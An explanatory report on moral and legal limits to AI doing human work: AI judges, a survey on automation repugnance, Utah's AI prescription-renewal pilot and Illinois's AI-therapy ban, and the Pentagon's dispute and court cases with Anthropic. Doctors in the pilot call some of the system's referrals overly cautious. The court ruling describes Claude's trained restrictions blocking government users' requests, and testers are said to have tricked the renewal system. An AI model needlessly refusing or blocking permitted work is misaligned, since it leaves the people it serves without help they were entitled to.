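Tasioulas treats explanations as part of the process, but Susskind thinks AI may eventually explain its decisions better than people do. Doctors who have to justify a diagnosis soon fall back on instinct and experience, and judges may not be very different. Who is right depends on what the explanation is for. A clear opinion from a machine is enough for a defendant who wants to understand how the law applies to the case, but even a persuasive one is not enough for a defendant who wants the reasons that actually produced the verdict. Volokh accepts that an AI judge might reach its decisions in a way that has nothing to do with the legal rules in its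 opinion, as long as the decisions fit those rules. Better tools for tracing an AI's reasoning could narrow the gap between its stated reasons and its actual ones, so this defence of human judges could also weaken as the technology improves.

Answerability is more durable, because even a machine that never makes a mistake can't resign in disgrace or go to prison. But answerability may not leave people much work, since one judge could sign hundreds of machine-written rulings a day and answer for all of them. That would satisfy a rule that someone must be responsible, but it would turn the judge into Korinek's human veneer.

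Reciprocity requires a person to do the judging. Tasioulas sees a kind of solidarity when one human being judges another, because both have a rational nature and the opportunity to exercise it. A legal scholar writing on Jotwell, a site that reviews new legal scholarship, defends juries similarly. Even when a jury reaches the same verdict a professional judge would have, its involvement acknowledges the burden that passing judgement places on people and makes the trial a democratic act. A signature at the bottom of a machine's ruling provides none of this, and if reciprocity matters, it will matter just as much as AI improves.

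Arguments from process can also support automation. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, argue that replacing officials' discretion with automated rules can make citizens freer and more equal. Someone applying for a benefit is in the power of the official who decides, even if the official is kind, and an automated rule removes that power. Tasioulas, too, leaves open the possibility that AI should sometimes replace a judge, but he thinks that looking at the process shows what might be lost.

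Susskind concludes that a moral limit is secure only if its supporters give no weight to results. If human judges convicted 100 of every 10,000 innocent defendants and AI judges convicted one, anyone who still insisted on human judges would have to think that solidarity was worth 99 more wrongful convictions. A few people would, but Susskind suspects that even they would begin to have doubts.

Courts have not yet had to decide whether they object to the outcomes of AI judging or to the process. Stern (2024), a judge of the New South Wales Court of Appeal, writes in *Commentary on John Tasioulas* that most jurisdictions believe AI "cannot and should not" replace judicial decisions, at least for now. Better AI could make "cannot" false, and "should not" would then hold only if the courts have a reason for it that doesn't depend on what AI can do.

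### Choices with no better answer

Susskind's moral tasks also include a broader one, making sure that AGI acts in line with human values. People might insist on keeping this task, and the Oxford philosopher Ruth Chang argues that they should keep at least part of it.

Chang's argument concerns what she calls hard choices. Someone deciding whether to become a commercial lawyer or a philosopher may find that neither career is better, but that they aren't equally good either. If they were, a small pay rise for the lawyer should settle the matter, but for most people it wouldn't. According to Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), Chang describes such options as "on a par", and distinguishes choices between them from those that are hard only because information is missing.

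Chang writes in a New Statesman article (2021) that AI designers usually leave out this possibility. They represent values as quantities on a single scale, so one option is always better or the two are equal. She proposes that AI should instead recognise hard choices and hand them to people, who settle them by committing to one option. Her team is building tools to do this, according to the Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model*.

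If Chang is right, better AI wouldn't remove the need for a person, because hard choices have no better answer for it to find. If hard choices turn out to be cases of missing information, a sufficiently good AI could settle them. Either way, her argument doesn't necessarily create paid work. A judge is paid to make hard choices in sentencing. But a client who can't decide whether to leave the house to the daughter who looked after her or to divide it equally may also face a hard choice, and she has to make it herself, so it creates no work for her lawyer.

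Ordinary people also seem to distinguish between applying moral rules and making moral decisions. In one experiment in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), 302 participants considered AI either checking compliance with moral rules or making moral decisions. Their average preference for AI was 46.9 for checking compliance and 34.5 for making decisions, though individual answers varied widely. In the decision-making group, 52% said that moral decisions are too emotional, subjective or complex to be made without people, compared with 33% in the compliance group. People who think AI can't handle complexity may change their minds if it improves.

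### Friis and Riley's survey

Asking people to imagine a better outcome is one way to find out whether they object to outcomes or to the process, but most polls don't do this. In a YouGov poll, 58% of Americans said it would be morally unacceptable for a military robot to decide whether to kill someone. Some may have feared that the robot would kill the wrong people, while others may have thought that no machine should decide, however accurate. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of attitudes in nine countries, measures only the objection of principle, for example with a statement that autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms.

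In *Performance or Principle* (2025), Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School studied both kinds of objection across most of the US labour market. They surveyed 2,357 adults about 940 occupations, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. The respondents matched the adult population by age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation. Each person rated a sample of the occupations twice, first with AI as it is now and then with AI that does the job better than people at a lower cost. Friis and Riley also used a scale from 1 to 7 to measure moral repugnance, the sense that using AI in a job is wrong whatever the benefits.

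With current AI, respondents supported automating 30% of occupations. With better and cheaper AI, they supported automating 58%. About 12% stayed off limits because respondents found automation morally repugnant. These figures come from the paper's abstract, which the blog post *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) reproduces along with some of the repugnance scores:

| Occupation | Repugnance score (1–7) |
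|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 |
| Therapists for couples and families | 5.64 |
| Judges and hearing officers in administrative cases | 5.62 |
| Athletes | 5.52 |
| Biostatisticians | 2.54 |
| Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| File clerks | 2.17 |

Most of Susskind's examples are near the top. But athletes scored almost as high as judges, and Susskind attributes the demand for human athletes to a preference for watching human achievement, not to morality. Either many Americans think a robot sprinter would be immoral, or some used the moral repugnance scale to say they wouldn't want to watch one.

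The increase from 30% to 58% supports Susskind's claim that many objections depend on outcomes. Respondents still didn't want to automate the other 42% of occupations, but they found automation repugnant in fewer than a third of those. The 42% include bakers and nuclear reactor operators, according to SUFE Academic Newsletter's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026). Some respondents may not have believed that an AI could run a reactor better than people do. Their disbelief could be mistaken for a principled objection, but it might disappear once such an AI existed.

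The results for individual occupations are also rough. Each person gave ten ratings, for a total of 23,570, but each occupation received only about 25. That is enough to show that people feel differently about clergy and file clerks, but not about clergy and childcare workers. And 12% of occupations needn't mean 12% of jobs, because each occupation counts once, however many people it employs.

### From attitudes to laws and spending

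Friis and Riley tested only one improvement, from today's AI to AI that is better and cheaper than people. Susskind's doubt about moral limits concerns much larger improvements. A person who rejects an AI judge that is slightly better than a human one might accept one that almost never convicts the innocent. Chan and Kurtis (2026), in *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, have registered an experiment in which they plan to ask about 1,500 US adults how much better, fairer or cheaper AI would have to be before they accepted it in roles such as judge or weapon operator. The experiment also includes a donation task with real incentives, because people can express a principle in a survey without giving anything up.

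People's stated wishes for automation can be a poor guide to how they use AI. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) compares records of how people used Anthropic's chatbot Claude in December 2024 and January 2025 with what US workers said they wanted to automate. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of use. This gap doesn't show that anyone was insincere, because those occupations may be small or their workers may have lacked access to a suitable tool. Riley thinks people may become less comfortable with automation once it starts. The survey didn't ask respondents about automating their own jobs.

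Attitudes affect demand and law in different ways. Someone who dislikes AI therapy can pay for a human therapist, so even a small minority with that preference can keep some therapists in work. A defendant can't choose the judge, so the state's decision to adopt or ban AI judges applies even to defendants who disagree with it. For work of this kind, attitudes matter only if they influence legislators. Friis and Riley cite the constraints on genetically modified crops, nuclear power and embryonic stem cell research as cases where public resistance had that effect.

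A law based on these attitudes might protect less work than the survey suggests. SUFE Academic Newsletter reports that support for using AI to assist people was 94% with current AI and almost 96% with better AI. So the public might insist on a human priest but not mind if AI writes the sermons, answers the parish's letters and advises on what to say to the bereaved. The occupation would survive, but priests would have far fewer tasks and there might be fewer of them.

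Public resistance to AI might also protect workers who need protection less. Friis and Riley found that the occupations where the public resists AI tend to pay more and employ a disproportionate share of white and female workers. File clerks can expect little public sympathy if AI takes their jobs, while therapists can expect more. Illinois already protects therapists by law, having banned AI therapy.

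## Utah lets an AI renew prescriptions and Illinois bans AI therapy

In January 2026, five months after Illinois banned AI therapy, Utah announced that software from the company Doctronic would renew prescriptions. Both states were dealing with chatbots that ask patients about their health and then do something the law had reserved for licensed professionals. Utah made its permission depend on evidence of how well the software works, while Illinois made no exception for software that works well.

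### What Doctronic's system may do

Utah relaxes its rules on AI through temporary contracts called regulatory mitigation agreements. The Utah Legislature defines these as agreements that let a company use AI despite a law that might interfere, on terms that can include safeguards and reports. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms for Doctronic. Despite the title, the parties signed it in October 2025. The state's licensing division agreed not to penalise the company for letting unlicensed software authorise prescription renewals. The agreement runs for twelve months, and the state can extend it once by up to twelve more.

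The list of eligible drugs has 192 entries, including common treatments for high blood pressure, depression, asthma and diabetes, as well as contraceptives, aspirin and vitamins, but no controlled substances. The system may renew a prescription that a licensed person has already written, for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a treatment or change a dose.

A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks a national database for a more recent prescription. It then asks what the drug is for and whether it is working, and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it sends a pharmacy the renewal, marked as coming from an AI.

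The AI must refer the case to a doctor if the patient's answers fall outside the guidelines, look complicated or conflict with one another, or if there is a newer prescription with a different dose. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and so can pharmacists who doubt a renewal.

Doctors check fewer decisions as the pilot goes on:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors check |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
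| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the system, but sets no minimum score for moving to the next phase. Utah was stricter with Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the rate at which doctors agree with Legion's system must exceed 98% over the first 250 requests and 99% over the next 1,000.

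Doctronic sends the state a monthly report with the number of approvals and refusals, the agreement rates, users' complaints and a random sample of cases. It must also report any harm it learns of. But a patient hospitalized with internal bleeding may never tell the company that renewed the blood thinner.

### Who answers for a bad renewal

A patient harmed by a renewal can seek any legal remedy against Doctronic, and the company has to cover claims against the state offices involved. The prescriber named on a renewal can be a doctor who works for Doctronic but didn't make the decision to renew. The licensing division won't discipline the doctor solely for being named without ever dealing with the patient.

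Fortune (2026) reported at the launch that Doctronic has malpractice insurance that covers the AI. Yet Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, proposed deleting the disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewals. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides prepared for the medical board, lists clearer liability terms among the improvements to the pilot.

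Nobody knows how a court would treat such a case. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, the health law professor Michelle Mello says courts haven't worked out how to handle malpractice by AI, mostly because nobody has asked them to.

### The first results

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* summarises the five months of results that Utah published in May 2026. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the reviewer asked for more information and a second doctor looked at the case. At least one doctor approved 97% of the recommended renewals. When the system referred a case instead of recommending renewal, doctors agreed 69% of the time and otherwise called it overly cautious.

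Out of 100 requests, the system would approve 72. The first doctor would accept about 66 of those and query about 6, and about 2 would still lack approval after a second doctor's review. Of the 28 requests it declined, doctors would also have declined about 19. Overall, the system and the first doctor would make the same decision about 85 times.

The 97% figure overstates the system's performance because only the disputed renewals got a second review, which could raise the figure but not lower it. Even so, it falls short of the 98% that Utah requires of Legion. A human doctor might not reach 98% either, since doctors agreed with the system about as often as they agreed with each other, according to the state's slides.

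Doctronic has also advertised a much higher figure, saying that its system matches doctors' decisions 99.2% of the time. According to the company's proposal to Utah, that figure is for treatment plans in a study of 500 urgent-care video visits. The study didn't test renewals, and the system's leading diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81% of those visits.

After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page. In analyses Doctronic gave the office, the disagreements between doctors and the system posed minor-to-moderate risks at worst. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found vulnerabilities, though the office thinks typical users are unlikely to come to harm. The office did not yet have robust evidence that the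 pilot helps patients, because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases.

After seven months, the pilot was still in phase one. Doctronic's own doctors had done the reviews, and the state had begun an independent evaluation. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. If it does, the safety record so far will come from a more cautious system than the one patients use.

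### Objections from doctors

On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after it went live. They argued that each refill requires a new clinical judgement, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on an outdated treatment for years.

The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. The second point is a good answer for phase one, but the pilot is meant to test whether the state can stop requiring that approval.

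The American College of Physicians objects especially to the later phases, arguing that agreement rates alone don't show that a system is safe to use without a doctor's approval. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) warns that human review becomes occasional once doctors stop checking every case.

The May memorandum defends the pilot by comparing it with how patients usually get refills. Many clinics approve refill requests from a queue with little individual review. In Utah, a pharmacist can already dispense an emergency refill, typically for 30 days, using only the pharmacy's records. On this view, critics are holding the AI to a standard that doctors and pharmacists don't meet. But the memorandum concedes that missing records matter most for long-term illness, which is what Doctronic's patients have.

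It considered making access to a patient's health record compulsory but decided against it, partly because an estimated 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. Instead, Doctronic would encourage patients to share their records or take a free video appointment, and would record why any patient declined. The memorandum argues that little risk remains because the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But it later proposes requiring up-to-date laboratory results for three blood thinners and a diuretic on the same list. The state's clinical advisers apparently thought these drugs needed closer monitoring.

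Utah removed several drugs, including one for irregular heartbeats, from the pilot after safety complaints, according to Matthew Perrone's Associated Press article *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). State officials have also set up a working group with the medical board.

### Utah's draft of a permanent rule

Utah has meanwhile allowed AI to do more. In October 2026 it approved three more pilots, including one for first prescriptions for acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The Doctronic agreement forbids first prescriptions. Mello had warned of this kind of scope creep, in which approving one use soon leads to many others.

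Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft law on medical AI that the state's AI office published on 24 November. The draft defines "meaningful review" as a licensed person evaluating the specific output for the specific patient before it takes effect, with the authority to reject it. Checking a sample or checking afterwards doesn't count. Neither does a review by a clinician who has too many cases or too little time to judge them.

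By that definition, Doctronic's system gets meaningful review only in phase one. The draft would allow the later phases only under a mitigation agreement, which could not waive malpractice liability. Anyone who controls a system that acts before a clinician reviews its output would be liable as a health care provider. That could include a hospital that configures the software, and a patient could recover full damages from any one controller.

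The draft is easier on clinicians. It would presume that a clinician who relied on a wrong AI output acted properly, unless a reasonable clinician would have caught the error. A clinician who overrules the AI may fare worse. Nonalgorithmic cites a Brown University experiment in which 652 adults judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. The share who sided with the patient was 56% when no AI was involved and 73% when an AI had flagged the bleed, but it fell to 49% when participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms.

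Both the presumption and the mock jurors give doctors a reason to go along with the AI. This could undermine the pilots, because Utah uses doctors' agreement as its main evidence that a system is safe. If agreeing also protects the doctor, a high agreement rate is weaker evidence that the AI is safe.

### What Illinois forbids

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, became law on 1 August 2025 after passing both chambers unanimously. It allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy to the public and bars companies from offering or advertising therapy by AI.

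The Act also bars therapists from using AI to make therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients, or detect emotions and mental states. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it. Therapists can use AI to schedule appointments, handle billing, write up notes and find referrals, but they remain fully responsible for what it produces. If AI helps with a recorded or transcribed session, the client must first receive written notice and give consent.

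The state's professional regulator investigates suspected violations and can impose fines of up to $10,000, Southern Illinois Now reports. The limit applies to each violation, so a company with thousands of users could owe far more. The Act doesn't cover religious counselling, peer support, or self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy. A company that advertises an AI therapist clearly breaks the law, but it's less clear how the law applies when someone tells a general-purpose chatbot about their depression.

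Illinois's ban on using AI to detect mental states shows how much its rules differ from Utah's. Utah requires Legion's system to refer a patient to a clinician immediately if it detects signs of suicidal thinking or mania. A therapist in Illinois who used software to look for the same signs in a client would probably break the law, even if the therapist made every treatment decision.

### Would either rule survive a better AI?

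| | Utah's agreement with Doctronic | Illinois Act |
|---|---|---|
| Act regulated | Renewing a listed drug | Providing therapy |
| Evidence required | Monthly data, mainly on agreement with doctors | None, since no result would qualify an AI |
| Supervision | Before each renewal, then afterwards, then by sample | A licensed person conducts the therapy |
| Liability | Patients can sue the company | Therapists are responsible for AI they use; violators pay fines |
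| What would change the rule | The AI office can amend or end the agreement | The legislature would have to amend the Act |

If a large trial showed that patients did better when AI treated them than when clinicians did, Utah would lose its main reason for having doctors check renewals. The AI office could relax the agreement, but permanent permission would still need a new law. The state's slides list several forms that permission might take, including a licence for AI systems after testing and a supervised "digital residency".

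Utah's pilot is poorly designed to produce that proof. An AI that is better than doctors must sometimes disagree with them, and an agreement rate counts every disagreement against the AI. To show that the AI was better, the state would need to compare the health of Doctronic's patients with that of similar people who renewed their prescriptions the usual way. The May memorandum says that people who choose to use the system may differ from other patients in unknown ways.

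The Illinois ban would stay in force however well AI performed, because it depends on who provides the therapy. Whether legislators would keep it depends on why they wanted it. The Act's stated purpose is to protect people from unlicensed or unqualified providers, including unregulated AI. That purpose supports testing and licensing AI therapists, but it would no longer support a complete ban if they passed the tests.

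According to a statement quoted in Data Privacy and Security Insider (2025), the Act was also aimed at "protecting the jobs of Illinois' thousands of qualified behavioral health providers". If AI were proven better at therapy, those jobs would be less secure and this aim more urgent. Such proof also wouldn't refute the belief that a suffering person should be heard by someone who can feel for them, but the Act's purpose clause doesn't mention that belief.

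### Access, safety and self-interest

Utah's best argument for AI renewals is access to care. All but five of its counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas, and an AI renewal takes minutes. Doctronic also cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicine as prescribed. But its co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes only about 30% of that problem to difficulty getting prescriptions, and his figure includes people who can't afford the drug, whom a faster renewal doesn't help.

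The case against Utah's approach is that it started treating patients before it had evidence about renewals. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania who isn't opposed to AI prescribing, told Perrone that the state should have demanded this evidence first. Checking every early decision reduces the danger, but some harms may be too rare to show up among 250 patients. If renewals seriously harmed one in 1,000 patients, there would be a 78% chance of seeing no such harm in phase one.

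Illinois avoids that danger, and its caution is easier to defend for therapy than for allergy tablets. A bad conversation with a suicidal person can do irreversible harm, and the patient has no prescription label or pharmacist as a safeguard. But the Act doesn't provide more therapists. People who can't find or afford one lose access to AI therapy, including any that might have helped them, though they can still confide in chatbots that aren't offered as treatment. The ban also prevents Illinois from running a pilot like Utah's, so it will have to rely on other states to find out whether AI therapy works.

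Professional self-interest probably plays a part in both debates. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a pro-AI think tank, attributes the resistance to medical AI mainly to health workers' economic fears. But the institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for licensing medical AI, also appeals to financial interests by promising investors certainty about liability, billing and insurance. Doctronic, too, earns more if doctors have less to check. These motives don't show who is right. Utah's doctors may have been protecting their income, but the state agreed with them about the heart drug.

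### The federal prescriber bill

A state can waive only its own laws. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees AI that directly affects medical decisions, and some experts think Doctronic's system falls under its authority. Doctronic regards the system as part of medical practice, which states regulate. Its executives wouldn't tell Perrone whether they had asked for the FDA's permission. The agency has so far signaled a hands-off approach.

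The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in January of that year, would let an AI system qualify as a prescriber under federal drug law if the state authorised it and the FDA had approved or cleared it. Utah's waiver alone would therefore not qualify an AI system, and other states could still allow only humans to prescribe. The bill went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce and will lapse unless Congress passes it by early January 2027.

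Senator Bill Cassidy's draft bill of October 2026 would have Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people, test paying for AI that performs a clinical function on its own. Permission to prescribe is worth much more to a company if an insurer will pay for the service.

### What a permission rule has to settle

A capability test asks how well an AI system does a task. Even with a perfect answer, legislators would still have to decide:

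- Which acts does the permission cover, and who can extend it to others?
- Does it still apply after the company changes the software?
- Who checks the system's decisions, and do they check before or after a patient is affected?
- Do the people who check have enough time and information to disagree, and what happens to them if they do?
- Can a patient insist on a person?
- Who pays if someone comes to harm, and can the company's terms of service change that?
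- Who can stop the system, and how would they learn that they should?
- What evidence would loosen the rule or end it, and who judges that evidence?
- Is the rule meant to protect patients, professionals' jobs or both?

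## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over weapons and surveillance

Anthropic set limits on how a government customer, the US Department of Defense, could use its AI model, Claude, whereas Utah and Illinois made rules for companies that sell medical AI. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused in February 2026, the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk and began removing Claude from its systems.

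### From contract terms to a ban

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms for military users were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always ruled out the two uses now in dispute. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and couldn't see how the military used Claude. The Pentagon didn't object to the limits at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

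That autumn, Pentagon officials told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a term permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on weapons and surveillance. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts include such a term.

The dispute worsened after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. The Pentagon then learned that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role in an operation abroad. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that this raised concerns Anthropic might disable its software, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that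 use of Claude.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors had never raised them, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats conflicted, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that it was essential.

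Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

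The Pentagon and Anthropic never reached a deal. By September, the Pentagon had moved 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026). It was due to move the rest by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

### Two laws and two rulings

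Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. The laws define a supply-chain risk in similar words, but the differences turned out to matter.

| | Federal district court in California, 27 August 2026 | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
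| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Did Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
| Did the government punish speech? | Yes | No |
| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, because the government acted first | Yes, because a hearing afterwards was enough |

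In California, Judge Rita Lin held that section 3252 targets covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly. The Pentagon based its whole case on a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it can't access, change or shut down a model once the military has installed it, and the government offered nothing to rebut this. Government lawyers instead argued that a future version might contain hidden changes. Lin replied that many other suppliers could also slip unwanted functions into an update. Anthropic differed from them in having asked questions and argued in public, so she concluded that the government was punishing its speech.

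Lin also found no sign that the Pentagon had considered milder measures, which the law requires it to do. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning military contractors from all business with Anthropic. But Lin accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose another AI supplier.

The D.C. Circuit considered the broader law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. (In one case, which both sides discussed in California, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem.) Katsas thought it didn't matter that Anthropic has no remote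 off switch, because the company shapes each new version through training and the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of surrounding words such as "sabotage" and concluded that it covers only subversive and deceptive acts. She warned that under the majority's reading, whichever company replaces Anthropic will have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. Her reading seems closer to what people usually mean by a supply-chain risk, though the majority can point out that Congress wrote "any person" where the older law has "an adversary".

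The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so both courts can be right about the definitions. They disagree more directly about speech. According to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the majority emphasised that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years and acted only once the company refused a contract term. Lin emphasised that the Pentagon had also tolerated the restrictions for two years, and acted the day after Amodei publicly criticised it.

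The dates don't show whether Anthropic was punished for its refusal or for its criticism, because Amodei's statement of 26 February contained both. The breadth of the punishment is better evidence. A disagreement over a contract explains why the Pentagon would drop Claude, but not why the president would ban it from agencies that have nothing to do with national security. Lin ruled on those wider orders, while the appeals court reviewed only the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude from its own supply chain.

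On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Supporters of the request include former defense secretary Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians, Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings in favour of the executive. These offer some support for the prediction, but they are a small sample. In the meantime, the Pentagon's designation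 under the 2018 law remains in force.

### Why Anthropic opposed autonomous weapons

Anthropic gave different reasons for the two limits in its terms. In emails to Michael, Amodei said that Claude could not currently conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He wrote that Anthropic based the proposed limits on its knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". In his public refusal, he also described some uses as beyond what "today's technology can safely and reliably do".

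This objection is about capability, so it would no longer apply if a later model could identify targets more reliably than trained soldiers, even in confusing conditions. The two sides would still have to agree on how reliable the model must be and how to test it. They could have started from the Pentagon's existing tests, which run each new Claude model on prompts that resemble real tasks.

In an essay published in January 2026, Amodei also discussed autonomous weapons and surveillance together and called for "bright red lines" to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". More reliable weapons make this danger worse, because a government that has them needs fewer soldiers who are willing to obey. But in the negotiations, Anthropic based its case against autonomous weapons on reliability, not on the argument from process that a machine should never decide to kill, however accurate it is.

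### Why Anthropic opposed mass surveillance

Amodei's main argument about surveillance was that AI allows surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". The Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator in 2021 that it bought commercial location data, including data from phones in the United States, and didn't believe it needed a warrant. Human analysts could follow only a few of the phones in such data, but an AI system could combine everyone's movements with their purchases and messages to produce a profile of each person.

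The ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups, made a similar case in a brief supporting Anthropic. They argued that the government already holds huge amounts of sensitive data, that AI could use it to invade privacy, discourage free speech and profile people unfairly, and that current law gives too little protection. More accurate AI would wrongly flag fewer people, but it wouldn't resolve these concerns, because it would also reveal more about everyone else.

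Anthropic also worried that Claude, when used for surveillance, might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, a technical problem that better AI could fix. The limit on surveillance therefore rests mostly, but not entirely, on rights.

| Reason Anthropic gave | Which limit it supports | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude isn't reliable enough | Autonomous weapons | Better AI, and tests that prove it |
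| Claude might collect more than the user intended | Surveillance | Better AI |
| The law doesn't cover what AI makes possible | Surveillance | New laws |
| Governments could use AI to dominate their own citizens | Both | Stronger checks on governments |

The first two reasons concern capability and the other two concern permission. Anthropic's public statements tended to blur the difference. On 27 February, the company said that no amount of "intimidation or punishment" would change its position on either limit. In court, it said that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". A reader could easily conclude that Anthropic would never allow Claude in an autonomous weapon, although in its emails it had objected only to allowing this now.

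If Anthropic had separated its reasons for the two limits, it could have offered to lift the limit on weapons once a model passed an agreed test and to keep the limit on surveillance until Congress updated the law. That might not have satisfied Hegseth, who objected to a supplier having any veto.

### What the law allows

How much the Pentagon would gain from a right to "all lawful uses" depends on what the law forbids, and US law doesn't forbid autonomous weapons. The main restriction is the Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last substantially revised in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This doesn't require a human in the loop, since a commander might exercise judgment by choosing where and when to switch on a weapon that then selects its own targets.

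Under the directive, senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the Pentagon can waive the review if the military need is urgent. The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive without asking Congress. If Anthropic had accepted the new term, the Pentagon could therefore have put Claude in any autonomous weapon that its own officials approved, as long as it followed the laws of war when using the weapon.

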